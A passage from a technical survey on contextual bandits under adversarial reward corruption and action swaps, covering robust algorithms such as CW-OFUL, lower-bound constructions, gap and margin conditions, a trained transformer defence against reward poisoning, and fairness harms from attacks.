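where τ is a threshold (α in the paper). The matrix V and the vector b, which LinUCB updates with $x_t x_t^\top$ and $r_t x_t$, now receive $\omega_t x_t x_t^\top$ and $\omega_t r_t x_t$. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged. The weights depend only on the learner's own uncertainty, and the algorithm makes no attempt to guess which rewards are false.

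In the simplest case, there is a single action whose only feature is the number 1, with λ = 1 and τ = 0.1, so the uncertainty s starts at 1. If the adversary raises the first reward by 1, ordinary ridge regression raises its estimate by 0.5. CW-OFUL gives the observation a weight of 0.1 and raises its estimate by only 0.09. However, CW-OFUL also learns more slowly from uncorrupted rewards. It needs about 180 observations to reduce s to 0.1, compared with 99 for ridge regression, and only then does it give every observation full weight.

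The proof of the regret bound has three steps.

1. The corruption in round t can now shift the estimate by at most $|c_t|\,\omega_t s_t$, which is at most $\tau|c_t|$. The total shift is at most τC. He and colleagues set τ to about $\sqrt d/C$, so the allowance for corruption is of order $\sqrt d$. The allowance for noise has that order anyway, so β grows only by a constant factor.
2. In rounds with full weight, the usual argument applies. The uncertainties add up to order $\sqrt{dT}$, and multiplying by β gives $d\sqrt T$.
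3. In rounds with reduced weight, $\omega_t s_t = \tau$, so $s_t = \omega_t s_t^2/\tau$. By the elliptic potential lemma, the sum of $\omega_t s_t^2$ is at most of order d. The uncertainties in these rounds therefore add up to order d/τ, and multiplying by β gives $d^{3/2}/\tau$, which is dC.

Up to logarithmic factors, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the true regret of the chosen actions is therefore of order

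$$d\sqrt T + dC .$$

In CW-OFUL's regret bound, corruption adds to the $\sqrt T$ term instead of multiplying it. An earlier algorithm, with a bound of order $d\sqrt T + dC\sqrt T$, guaranteed sublinear regret only for C well below $\sqrt T$. CW-OFUL has sublinear regret whenever C is sublinear, and corruption up to $\sqrt T$ doesn't change the order of its regret. Known lower bounds match both terms of its bound up to logarithmic factors. If C = 0, the threshold becomes infinite, all weights equal 1 and the algorithm reduces to OFUL.

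For action replacement with a separate vector for each action, the reduction gives a regret bound of order $dK\sqrt T + dKA$, and measuring regret on the executed actions adds another $A$. So if $d$ and $K$ are fixed, a learner that knows a sublinear limit on the number of swaps keeps its true regret sublinear. An adversary who stays within that limit can't capture the learner for a target action that is worse than the best action by a fixed gap.

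This does not contradict Proposition 1, under which the adversary can capture every learner with sublinear regret. Without attacks, CW-OFUL has sublinear regret of order $dK\sqrt T + dK\bar A$ if it assumes a limit of $\bar A$ swaps. The attack in Proposition 1 can take as many swaps as this regret divided by αγ, which is more than $\bar A$. The attack still works for an adversary who can exceed the limit.

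### How much protection the bound gives

In the worked example with click rates of 0.45x, 0.25x and 0.10x, the stacked vector has three entries. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a million rounds is 3,000 + 3A clicks. A captured learner loses at least 197,000 clicks, so the bound would rule out capture by any adversary with fewer than about 65,000 swaps.

The bound is far less reassuring with the constants and logarithms from the proof included. It passes 197,000 at a corruption of roughly 100, so over a million rounds the theorem protects this site against only about a hundred swaps. The protection improves over longer horizons, because the bound grows more slowly than the captured learner's loss. In larger problems, the bound can guarantee nothing even without the constants. On Liu and Lai's synthetic data, the adversary who didn't know the rewards needed about 84,000 swaps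 to capture LinUCB. With 60 dimensions, the term dKA is then about five million, five times the number of rounds. As with the attacks, the algorithm may do much better in practice than the proof guarantees.

The learner needs to know only an upper limit on C. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) makes this explicit for generalized linear models and an adversary who sees the chosen action. Setting the limit too high can only loosen the regret bound, but the guarantee no longer holds if the limit is below C. The next section covers how well a learner can do without any limit.

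It is less clear where a website would get such a limit. Liu and Lai call the assumption reasonable because no algorithm could withstand unlimited attacks. That explains why the theorem needs a limit, but not why the site should believe any particular number. An insider who controls the server that delivers the pages can swap any number of actions, limited only by the risk of detection.

### Extensions from 2026

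Two papers from 2026 still assume the strong adversary and the known limit on C but relax other assumptions. The table gives their bounds up to logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Rewards and actions | Regret bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CW-OFUL (He and colleagues) | fixed parameter vector, changing actions, noise with light tails | $d\sqrt T + dC$ |
| CR-Hvt-UCB (Tani and Futami) | fixed parameter vector, changing actions, noise with a finite moment of order p, where 1 < p ≤ 2 | $dT^{1/p} + dT^{1/p-1/2}\max(1, C)$ |
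| CRW-FTRL (Di and Gu) | parameter vector that may change every round, K fixed actions, no contexts | $\sqrt{dT\log K} + dC$ |

*Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (Tani and Futami, 2026) addresses noise that occasionally takes extreme values. Such noise doesn't arise with clicks, but it might if the reward were the amount a customer spends. The algorithm replaces the squared error in the regression with the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors, so a single extreme reward has limited influence. Like CW-OFUL, it also gives less weight to rewards for uncertain actions.

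If the noise has finite variance, p is 2 and the bound has the same order as that of CW-OFUL. If the variance is infinite, each unit of corruption adds more to the bound, about 19 times as much for p = 1.4 and a million rounds. Applying the bound to action replacement requires counting changes in mean rewards, because without an upper limit on rewards, a single swap can change the recorded reward by any amount.

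Tani and Futami tested CR-Hvt-UCB over 5,000 rounds with ten-dimensional features and an adversary who reversed the sign of the mean reward until the total corruption reached 100. With noise of infinite variance, the regret of an earlier robust algorithm grew almost linearly even without corruption. The regret of CR-Hvt-UCB was sublinear in both cases, though higher with corruption.

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) considers a harder environment, in which one adversary picks a new reward vector every round and a strong adversary also alters the observed rewards. Dividing rewards by small probabilities is dangerous in this setting. The paper's algorithm limits the effect of each observation on its reward estimates, however rarely the learner picks the action. Its regret bound improves on that of Liu and colleagues, whose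 first term was $\sqrt{d^3T}$.

The result does not cover contexts, though. The learner knows a fixed list of actions from the start, and its regret is relative to the best single action on that list. On the news site, the learner would be compared with the single article that is best across all readers. CW-OFUL is compared with the best article for each reader, but its guarantee requires the reward vector to stay the same.

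### A defence trained against one attacker

All the algorithms above come with a proof that covers every adversary within the limit. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, instead trained a defence. Their learner is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. It takes the record of past actions and rewards and outputs the next action. Its parameters stay fixed during use, so it learns about a new problem only from this growing record. This is called in-context learning.

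The attackers in this study alter rewards but do not swap actions. During training, 200 bandit problems run in parallel, each with its own attacker. The attackers learn to lower the learner's true reward, while the transformer learns to identify the best action from the falsified records. A non-adaptive attacker adds a fixed amount to the reward of each action. An adaptive attacker is also a transformer and reacts to what has happened so far.

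The main test uses five actions with mean rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. The attacker can alter the reward in 40% of the 500 rounds, with a penalty if the changes exceed a budget. The table shows the average regret over ten runs against attackers trained to fool the transformer. A learner that picked actions at random would have a regret of about 167.

| Learner | Non-adaptive attacker | Adaptive attacker | No attack |
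| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer trained against non-adaptive attackers | 22.8 | 88.1 | 13.8 |
| Transformer trained against adaptive attackers | 38.0 | 37.1 | 21.3 |
| Thompson sampling | 106.3 | 90.2 | 9.1 |
| UCB with extreme rewards removed | 88.4 | 85.1 | 15.8 |

The first transformer did far better than the standard algorithms against the kind of attacker it had trained with. Its regret almost quadrupled against an adaptive attacker, and it did no better than Thompson sampling, which has no defence. The 95% interval around 88.1 is about 20 either way, so the small differences in that column mean little. Training against adaptive attackers gave similar results against both kinds of attacker, but raised regret when nobody attacked. It is unknown whether that defence would withstand a third kind of attacker, such as one that swaps actions.

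The trained defence did clearly better in one test, with linear rewards, two-dimensional features and ten actions. Its regret under attack was 2.5, compared with 37.7 for LinUCB and 37.5 for a version of LinUCB designed to resist corruption. If an attacker alters 40% of all rewards, the corruption $C$ grows linearly with the number of rounds $T$. A bound like $d\sqrt T + dC$ then grows linearly too, so it doesn't guarantee sublinear regret. The transformer can still do well against such an attacker because it has learned from its training problems which rewards are plausible and how its attackers tend to falsify them.

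## What good performance without attacks costs under attack

CW-OFUL must be given a limit on the corruption before it starts, and a website rarely has a reliable figure. Ideally, a learner would lose little when nobody attacks and adjust by itself when somebody does, but against a strong adversary this is possible only up to a point. Suppose a learner's expected regret without attacks is at most R(T) on every problem. Then there is a problem on which an adversary can force expected regret of order T with corruption of order R(T)/d (He et al., Theorem 4.12).

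### Hiding the best action

The proof compares two noiseless environments, each with d actions and contexts that do not change. Each action's reward is a separate entry of the parameter vector, so trying one action gives no information about the others' rewards.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Each other action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First environment, no attack | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Second environment, true rewards | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
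| Second environment, observed rewards during the attack | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Action 1 is best in the first environment and action 2 is best in the second. In the second, the adversary lowers the reward of action 2 to 1/8 whenever the learner picks it. While the attack lasts, the learner gets the same data in both environments. How much the adversary has to change depends on how often the learner picks action 2.

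1. In the first environment, every pick other than action 1 loses 1/8. The learner therefore makes at most 8R(T) such picks in expectation.
2. These picks are spread over d − 1 actions, so at least one action gets at most 8R(T)/(d − 1) of them in expectation. Call it action 2.
3. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1/2 the learner picks action 2 at most 16R(T)/(d − 1) times.
4. In the second environment, the adversary falsifies that many picks of action 2. Each costs 1/4, so the total corruption is at most 4R(T)/(d − 1).
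5. With probability at least 1/2, the learner never gets past the falsified picks. It then behaves as it would in the first environment and loses at least 1/8 in every round in which it doesn't pick action 2.

The expected regret in the second environment is therefore at least

$$\frac{1}{16}\left(T - \frac{16\,R(T)}{d-1}\right),$$

which is linear in T when R(T) is sublinear. For ten actions, a million rounds and R(T) = 10,000, a corruption of about 4,400 is enough to force an expected regret of at least 61,000. If the learner is better and R(T) is 1,000, about 440 is enough.

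The choice of action 2 depends on the algorithm, so each algorithm has its own bad environment. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* extends the argument to Gaussian noise, with an adversary who subtracts a fixed amount from each reward without changing the noise. The argument also applies to guarantees that hold only with high probability, because a failure probability of $1/T^2$ adds almost nothing to the expected regret.

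### Less exploration makes the attack cheaper

The proof uses the learner's regret only in the first environment, which is easy because one action is clearly best. Many algorithms do much better there than their worst-case bound. UCB, with the exploration bonus given earlier and σ = 0.1, picks each inferior action only about 80 times in a million rounds, for a total regret of about 90. In the second environment, an adversary can therefore hide the best action by falsifying about 80 rewards, a total corruption of about 20. UCB's regret is then about 125,000.

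UCB does well in the first environment because it soon stops trying actions that look bad. But when a learner rarely tries an action, the adversary can falsify that action's entire record with few manipulations. This fits Liu and Lai's experiments, in which ε-greedy tried the target action least often without an attack and also took the fewest manipulations to steer to it.

To withstand more corruption, a learner has to keep trying actions that look inferior. If it keeps its expected regret in the second environment below about 62,000 when the corruption is 1,000, the proof implies that it must incur regret of at least 2,250 in the first environment, 25 times as much as UCB. That regret corresponds to an average of 2,000 picks for each of the nine inferior actions.

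### Choosing how much corruption to withstand

CW-OFUL, which gives less weight to rewards for uncertain actions, can run without knowing C if its designer supplies a guess $\bar C$. He and colleagues show that, up to logarithmic factors, its regret is of order

$$d\sqrt T + d\bar C$$

as long as C is at most $\bar C$. Above $\bar C$, they offer only the trivial bound of order T. The designer pays for the guess whether or not anyone attacks. The table shows the bound for d = 10 and a million rounds, without constants and logarithms.

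| Corruption the learner is tuned to withstand | Regret bound, with or without an attack of that size |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 110,000 |
| 50,000 | 510,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,010,000 |

Tuning for C = 1,000, which is √T, keeps the regret bound on the order of 10,000. Tuning for C = 50,000 raises it to about 500,000, even if nobody attacks. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that is half the learner's maximum possible regret, and the bound in the last row guarantees nothing.

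No other algorithm can improve much on this trade-off. By Theorem 4.12, any learner that withstands corruption C must have worst-case regret of at least order dC without attacks, and CW-OFUL's is about that large. He et al. conclude that CW-OFUL is optimal, up to logarithmic factors, among algorithms with the same worst-case regret without attacks. For example, an algorithm with worst-case regret of order $T^{3/4}$ without attacks can withstand corruption up to order $T^{3/4}/d$.

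The theorem still applies when the learner is given the correct limit, because the learner still can't detect whether an attack is happening. The correct limit only helps the designer avoid adding too much or too little protection.

Setting $\bar C = \sqrt T$ preserves the order of the worst-case bound. Tani and Futami get the same threshold for noise with extreme values, where their algorithm keeps its attack-free regret rate under corruption up to order √T without knowing C. On easy problems, however, a learner with this much protection has to give up the very low regret that UCB achieves, a loss that the worst-case bound doesn't show.

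### Bounds that grow with the attack

*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) studies the same problem for K actions without contexts. (This is a different team from Wang et al., who devised the test for attackable problems.) It first shows that some damage is unavoidable even if the learner knows C. Suppose one action gives a reward of ε and all the others give 0. Whenever the learner picks the good action, the adversary reports a reward of 0, which it can do C/ε times. After (C/ε) × K/2 rounds, the learner has tried at least half of the actions no more than C/ε times each. If the good action is among them, the learner has observed only zeros and has lost ε in nearly every round. The total loss is then at least C(K/2 − 1), which is of order KC. With ten actions and C = 1,000, that is 4,000.

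If the learner doesn't know C, Wang and colleagues obtain a regret bound of order

$$\sqrt{KT} + KC^2 ,$$

up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm works in phases that double in length. In each phase it tries the remaining actions equally often and then discards those that look clearly worse than the leader, with an allowance for corruption. The allowance starts large and later halves from phase to phase, so at some point it may become too small and the algorithm may discard the best action. By then the phases are long enough that C units of corruption can shift an average only slightly, so an action nearly as good should remain.

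The proof covers corruption C up to √T/K, which is 100 for ten actions and a million rounds, and treats the bound as trivial above that. But KC² reaches T only at C = √(T/K), about 316, so the proof does not cover values of C between 100 and 316.

The KC² term guarantees less than the gradual decline in performance it suggests as attacks grow. Liu and colleagues point out that tuning an algorithm for $\bar C = \sqrt T$ already gives a bound of order √T + C² if d is fixed. The tuning protects the learner up to C = √T, and beyond that C² exceeds T, so the bound holds automatically. In the example with ten actions, CW-OFUL tuned for $\bar C = 1{,}000$ has a bound of 20,000 for every C up to 1,000. The bound of Wang and colleagues starts at about 3,200, passes 20,000 at C ≈ 41 and reaches 103,000 at C = 100.

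The square is nevertheless unavoidable. Wang and colleagues prove that if a learner's regret is at most of order $T^\alpha + C^\beta$ for every C, with α between 1/2 and 1, then β must be at least 1/α. Without attacks, such a learner has regret of order $T^\alpha$, so corruption of order $T^\alpha$ can force linear regret. At that level of corruption, $C^\beta$ must be at least of order T, so αβ ≥ 1. For α = 1/2, this gives β ≥ 2. By the same argument, no learner can have regret bounded by a power of log T plus a fixed power of C.

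They also run several copies of a robust algorithm, each tuned for a different C, under a second algorithm that learns which copy to use. One version has a regret bound of order $\sqrt{KC}\,T^{2/3}$, which stays sublinear for corruption up to nearly $T^{2/3}$ when K is fixed. In the example, its bound is already about 32,000 at C = 1, ten times the phased algorithm's bound.

### An adversary who has to commit first

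Against a weak adversary, a learner that doesn't know the amount of corruption can do almost as well as one that does. In the second environment above, if the learner chooses at random, a weak adversary has to plan the change in every round to be sure of hiding action 2. The planned corruption $C_\infty$ is then T/4, or 250,000 over a million rounds, compared with about 4,400 for the strong adversary when R(T) was 10,000.

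According to Wang and colleagues, corruption of order √T can force linear regret if the adversary sees the chosen action, but a weak adversary needs corruption of order T. The √T figure applies to learners whose regret without attacks is of order √T. Learners with higher regret without attacks may withstand more corruption, and UCB on an easy problem withstands far less.

For linear bandits with a fixed set of actions, Liu et al. cite a general method that removes the need to know $C_\infty$ and multiplies the regret bound by only log T. He et al. apply the same method to CW-OFUL to get a bound of order $d\sqrt T + dC_\infty$ for changing contexts, up to logarithmic factors. The method requires the adversary to fix its changes before the learner randomly decides which copy of the algorithm will act, so its guarantee doesn't cover a strong adversary.

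Pricing shows more clearly how randomness helps. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (Castiglioni and Stradi, 2026) studies a seller who sees a description of each buyer, posts a price and learns only whether the buyer accepts. The most a buyer would pay is linear in the description, and the adversary can falsify the sale signal in C rounds. A seller who knows C can keep regret at order $dC + d^2\log T$. A seller who doesn't know C can still achieve order $dC + d^2\log T + d\log^2 T$ with high probability, provided the adversary decides whether to attack each round before the seller draws a price.

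Once the seller's algorithm has an estimate of what a buyer would pay, it usually charges that amount or slightly less, but occasionally it charges slightly more. If earlier false signals have pushed the estimate too low, a sale at the higher price exposes the error. An adversary who commits before seeing the price doesn't know which rounds will contain these checks, while one who saw the price could falsify only the checks.

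Not knowing C still worsens the regret bound a seller can guarantee in this setting. Castiglioni and Stradi prove that no seller who doesn't know C can guarantee, with probability at least 1 − 1/T, regret of order C plus a term that grows more slowly than log² T. Their proof again uses two environments. In the first, buyers would pay 1/2 and nobody attacks. In the second, buyers would pay 1, and the adversary imitates the first environment during a period when the seller rarely tests prices above 1/2.

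An adversary who replaces actions will usually be strong, because whoever intercepts the instruction to show an article can also read it. A website therefore shouldn't count on the better bounds for weak adversaries.

### Whether swaps can do the same

The lower bounds in He et al. and Wang et al. are for an adversary who alters rewards. They extend to an adversary who replaces actions only if those replacements can produce the false rewards used in the proofs.

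In the second environment of He and colleagues, the false reward is 1/8. If there are at least three actions, another action has a true reward of 1/8, and the adversary can execute it whenever the learner picks action 2. The learner then observes exactly what it would under the reward attack, so 16R(T)/(d − 1) swaps are enough to force linear regret. Against UCB, about 80 swaps in a million rounds are enough. The argument also works for the version with Gaussian noise, because the replacement action has the right mean and the same noise. Swaps can also produce the false reward of 0 in the lower bound of order KC, because all the other actions give that reward.

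The construction fails with only two actions, because the true rewards in the second environment are then 1/4 and 3/8, and no mixture of them averages 1/8. The adversary must instead use the attack described earlier for when the target is the worst action, which needs more swaps. For a fixed gap, that attack forces linear regret with order $\sqrt{T\,R(T)}$ swaps, which is $T^{3/4}$ if R(T) is √T.

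With contexts, the adversary can hide an action in just one of them. Suppose a site has d equally common types of reader and learns about each type separately. In an environment like the first one, the learner's 8R(T) inferior picks are spread over d(K − 1) combinations of reader type and article. At least one combination gets at most 8R(T)/(d(K − 1)) of them in expectation, so hiding the best article from that type of reader takes even fewer swaps. The attack also does less damage, since it affects only one reader in d.

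All these environments are hand-picked, and a real site may not have a suitable replacement action. For a given site and target, the earlier limit of R(T)/(αγ) on non-target choices serves the same purpose wherever the attack is feasible. That limit doesn't shrink as the number of actions grows, because it counts every choice other than the target, whereas the two-environment attack hides a single action.

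The adversary may not have to replace all of those choices. In the earlier worked example, gardening already earns less than politics, so an adversary promoting politics only has to replace sports.

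## What gap and margin conditions add

The worst-case bounds for contextual bandits allow for near-ties between the best two actions in every context. In real problems the best action is often clearly better than the others, and a learner with honest feedback then has far less regret than √T. These clear differences don't make the learner harder to fool, because the adversary decides how large they appear. If the adversary can attack only a limited number of times, clear differences mostly reduce the regret that would exist without an attack.

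### Two ways to limit near-ties

The minimum gap Δ is the smallest nonzero amount, over all rounds, by which any available action falls short of the best one. If Δ = 0.04, every wrong choice loses at least 0.04 clicks.

The margin condition is weaker, because it allows near-ties but limits how often they occur. Write lead(x) for the difference in mean reward between the best and the next best action in context x. The condition holds with exponent a if there is a constant B such that, for every u > 0,

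$$\Pr\big(0 < \text{lead}(x) \le u\big) \le B\,u^{a} .$$

The exponent a is unrelated to the a that labels actions. The margin condition excludes exact ties, since choosing either tied action adds no regret. When a = 0, the condition imposes no restriction, and a larger a means fewer near-ties. A positive minimum gap satisfies the condition for every a.

Suppose each reader has a number z, and these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Sports leads politics by 0.2(z − ½), so politics is the better article for readers with z below ½. The better article's lead is at most u for a share 10u of readers, which gives a = 1. If that lead were 0.4(z − ½)² instead, it would be small over a wider range of z around ½, and a would be only ½.

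Near-ties are hard to avoid on a site that personalises. If mean rewards change continuously with the reader and different readers have different best articles, there must be a tie somewhere in between. *Nonparametric Bandits with Covariates* (2010), an early paper on the margin condition for bandits, shows that with two actions, if the margin exponent is too large for how smoothly the rewards vary, one action is best for everybody. A positive minimum gap is therefore realistic mainly when readers come in a few separate types.

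### Why fewer near-ties mean faster learning

Suppose the learner's reward estimates are off by about ε. It then picks the wrong action only when the best action's expected reward exceeds the next best by less than roughly ε. Under the margin condition, this happens in about an $\varepsilon^a$ fraction of contexts. Each mistake loses about ε in reward, so the expected loss per round is of order $\varepsilon^{1+a}$.

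With linear rewards and enough data on every action, ε shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$. Summing the losses over T rounds gives regret of order $T^{(1-a)/2}$ for a below 1, log T for a = 1, and a constant for a above 1. Ignoring constants, the regret over a million rounds is 1,000 for a = 0, about 32 for a = ½ and about 14 for a = 1. *Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2019) lists several algorithms that achieve log T at a = 1. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) proves that, with two actions and a above 1, even a greedy learner, which always picks the action with the best estimate, has constant expected regret if the contexts are varied enough.

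A minimum gap helps LinUCB for a related reason. The regret in any round is either zero or at least Δ, so it is at most its square divided by Δ. By the elliptical potential lemma, the squared confidence widths, including the multiplier, sum to order d² over all rounds, up to logarithmic factors. Total regret is therefore of order d²/Δ, with no √T factor.

### The adversary creates its own gap

Gap and margin conditions apply to the true rewards, but the learner observes only the perceived rewards. Under Liu and Lai's attack, the perceived environment has a minimum gap of at least αγ (the attack margin times the target's smallest mean reward), even if the true rewards include many near-ties.

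The gap-dependent guarantee now helps the adversary, because it limits perceived regret to order d²/(αγ), and therefore non-target choices to order d²/(αγ)². In the earlier worked example, the click rates are 0.45x for sports, 0.25x for politics (the target) and 0.10x for gardening, with x between 1 and 2. The stacked vector has d = 3, and αγ is 0.075. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the limit over a million rounds is 1,600 non-target choices, compared with 40,000 under the general regret bound of order $d\sqrt T$.

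This calculation doesn't depend on how far the truly best action leads the others. If the click rate of sports rose to 0.50x, the adversary would make the same swaps and the learner would record clicks with the same distribution as before, but the site would lose more.

A large gap between the target and the worst action helps the adversary. In Liu and Lai's simulations without contexts, the adversary had to change more actions when the noise was larger relative to that gap, consistent with their bound. In the worked example, lowering gardening's click rate from 0.10x to 0.05x would raise αγ to 0.1 and cut the limit from 1,600 to 900. A site could make the attack harder by dropping articles that are clearly worse than all the others.

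Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, prove that a margin condition alone offers no protection. One of their algorithms, for linear rewards, explores at random for order log T rounds, then uses the resulting estimates to rule out actions that look clearly worse for the current reader. They assume a = 1 and that each action is clearly best for some fixed share of readers. Even so, an adversary who alters rewards can force linear regret with a corruption C that grows no faster than a power of log T. They say the result extends to the algorithm of Hu and colleagues when there are two actions.

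The adversary can carry out this attack on the linear algorithm using only swaps, without a third, worse action. Suppose that, during the exploration phase, it runs politics whenever the learner picks sports, and sports whenever the learner picks politics. The learner ends the phase with its two estimates swapped. The adversary can then stop, because for every reader with a clear preference, the learner rules out the better article and never tries it again. The attack takes only order log T swaps.

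### A gap when the attack is limited

CW-OFUL, which gives less weight to rewards for uncertain actions, benefits from a gap when it knows a limit on the corruption. He and colleagues prove that its regret is then of order

$$\frac{d^2}{\Delta} + dC ,$$

up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm doesn't need to know Δ. In rounds with full weight, the squaring argument above replaces $d\sqrt T$ with d²/Δ. The rounds with reduced weight still contribute dC. He and colleagues point out that an earlier algorithm had a bound of order d²C/Δ, in which a small gap made every unit of corruption more expensive.

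The adversary in this theorem sees the chosen action, so the bound also covers A swaps if we use the stacked vector and replace C with A. In the worked example, sports leads politics by at least 0.20, so Δ = 0.20. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this gap lowers the bound from 3,000 + 3A to 45 + 3A, or from 3,300 to 345 for 100 swaps. But the gap barely changes the earlier comparison with a captured learner, which loses at least 197,000 clicks. The number of swaps needed for capture rises only from about 64,700 to about 65,700.

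A gap doesn't remove the need for a limit either, because the two environments used to prove the lower bound for unknown corruption both have a minimum gap of 1/8.

For linear rewards with a = 1, Zhang and Wang get regret of order log² T + C from an algorithm that knows C. Corruption can shift an estimate based on t rounds by about C/t. Once t is well above C, this error shrinks fast enough that the remaining rounds add only order C to regret. No learner can do better than order C, and the same holds for swaps. If the adversary shows gardening in the first A rounds whatever the learner picks, the learner can't tell the articles apart during those rounds and can only guess which is best.

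Their model has a separate vector for each action, as in Liu and Lai's attack, so the result applies to swaps without stacking. But it has two serious restrictions. First, every action must be clearly best for some readers, which rules out the worked example, where sports is best for everyone. Second, the constant is very large. With ten actions, six-entry contexts and rewards between 0 and 1, the algorithm adds at least 384,000 exploration rounds for each unit of C, so with C = 3 it would explore for more than a million rounds.

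### Smooth rewards

Hu and colleagues warn that a linear model rarely holds exactly, so an algorithm that relies on one may have linear regret in practice. A more cautious assumption is that mean rewards vary smoothly with the context. The smoothness β (not LinUCB's multiplier) says roughly how many continuous derivatives they have. A learner can then estimate the reward for one reader only from similar readers. Without an attack, Hu and colleagues show that the best achievable regret is of order

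$$T^{(\beta + d - a\beta)/(2\beta + d)} ,$$

up to logarithmic factors and as long as the exponent isn't negative.

Local estimates give the adversary an opening, because it can concentrate its corruption on a small group of readers. Suppose the learner uses readers within a distance h. There are about $Th^d$ of them, so corruption C can shift their average by about $C/(Th^d)$. A smaller h makes this worse, while a larger h adds an error of about $h^\beta$ because the readers are less alike. The two errors balance at

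$$\varepsilon = \left(\frac{C}{T}\right)^{\beta/(\beta+d)} .$$

The learner doesn't know which readers the adversary has targeted, so it has to allow for this error everywhere. Multiplying the loss per round, $\varepsilon^{1+a}$, by T gives the cost of corruption that Zhang and Wang prove, up to logarithmic factors:

$$C^{\beta(1+a)/(\beta+d)}\; T^{(d-a\beta)/(\beta+d)} \quad \text{if } a\beta < d, \qquad C \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

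The switch at aβ = d occurs because the algorithm runs in phases of increasing length. When aβ is below d, longer phases incur more regret, so the last phase contributes most of the total. Longer phases incur less regret when aβ is above d, so most of the total comes from the first phases, where the adversary may have falsified nearly every reward for about C rounds.

The table shows both parts of the regret for d = 4, a million rounds and C = 1,000, without constants and logarithms.

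| Smoothness β | Margin exponent a | Regret without corruption | Added by corruption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | ½ | 5,600 | 31,600 |
| 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 | 250 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |

With β = 2 and a = 1, ε is 0.1. About a tenth of readers are then too close to a tie for the learner to decide, and it loses up to 0.1 on each, or up to 10,000 over a million rounds. The theorem assumes that a is at most 1, so only greater smoothness can reduce this loss further. The loss reaches the minimum of C at β = 4.

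Zhang and Wang also prove a matching lower bound for aβ up to d, but only for learners that must meet a fairness requirement under every attack within the budget. A learner without that requirement might do better.

The upper bound covers up to 1,000 swaps if rewards lie between 0 and 1, because it applies to an adversary who sees the context and the chosen action. Swaps may do less damage than the bound allows, since exchanging two nearly tied articles barely changes the mean reward. To do much damage, the adversary would probably need another article that performs clearly better or worse with the same readers.

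### Varied contexts

A different kind of condition lets a learner cope with corruption of unknown size. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, study linear rewards with one shared parameter vector and features that vary at random from round to round. Their condition, context diversity, requires that even the features $x_t$ of the actions a greedy learner picks vary in every direction. For some $\lambda_0 > 0$ and every vector v of length 1,

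$$\mathbb{E}\big[\langle x_t, v\rangle^2 \mid \text{past}\big] \ge \lambda_0 .$$

Every pick then provides information about the whole parameter vector. After t rounds, corruption C can shift the estimate by at most about $C/(\lambda_0 t)$, and these errors add up to $C\log T/\lambda_0$. The greedy learner's regret is therefore of order

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_0}\left(\sqrt{dT} + C \log T\right),$$

apart from a logarithm in the first term, and the learner never needs to know C. Since features have length at most 1, $\lambda_0$ can't exceed 1/d, so the corruption term is at least of order dC log T.

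This doesn't contradict the lower bound for unknown corruption, under which a learner with low regret when not attacked must be vulnerable. The proof of that bound uses contexts that never change, so a learner gets no information about an action it avoids. With diverse contexts, the other actions keep providing evidence about the avoided one, and the adversary would have to falsify that evidence too. In the lower bound's environments $\lambda_0$ is zero, and *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2021) notes that the greedy bound is meaningless in that case.

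In Bogunovic and colleagues' simulations, an adversary reversed the sign of the mean rewards until it used up its budget of 50. After 5,000 rounds, regret was still growing linearly when the features had no random variation, but had nearly levelled off when they had enough. LinUCB and Thompson sampling seemed to benefit from this variation too, although the theorem covers only the greedy learner. All three also recovered on film ratings from MovieLens, with 30 random films to choose from in each round. Bogunovic and colleagues warn, however, that stronger attacks might succeed.

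For clicks, the bound also holds for swaps, with A in place of C. If d and $\lambda_0$ are fixed, an adversary needs at least order T/log T swaps to force linear regret, even if the learner is not given an estimate of that number in advance.

This protection depends on the shared vector. If each action has its own vector, the learner gains no information about politics by picking sports, however varied the readers are. In the stacked version, the chosen action's feature vector is zero in every other action's block, so $\lambda_0$ is zero. Liu and Lai's synthetic experiments used random contexts with separate vectors, and their attack succeeded against all three learners.

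### Harm that regret doesn't measure

Regret measures the site's losses, and a seller or author can lose a great deal while the site loses nothing. Zhang and Wang call a learner fair if, in every context and round, it gives one action a higher probability than another only when the first action's true mean reward is higher. For linear rewards with a = 1, fairness raises the best achievable regret from order log T to order log² T, because the learner must keep choosing at random between actions it can't yet rank.

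They then consider two actions with smooth rewards that tie exactly for some range of contexts. An adversary falsifies early rewards in that range so that the learner drops one of the two actions there. The attack needs corruption that grows no faster than a power of log T, yet it causes a number of unfair decisions proportional to T. The regret bound keeps its order because choosing between tied actions adds no regret and the damage doesn't spread to other contexts. If two restaurants tie for 200,000 of a site's million readers, one of them could lose its share of those views without adding to the site's regret there. The margin condition doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't cover exact ties.

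The robust algorithms keep the fairness guarantee if they are given C, with the trade-offs described above. In a simulation with ten actions and C = 200, an adversary made five of the actions look bad. The fair algorithm without a defence did poorly on both regret and fairness, while the robust version had much lower regret and made fewer unfair decisions. The exploration phase required by the theory would have lasted longer than the test's 10,000 rounds, so the simulation presumably used a smaller constant.

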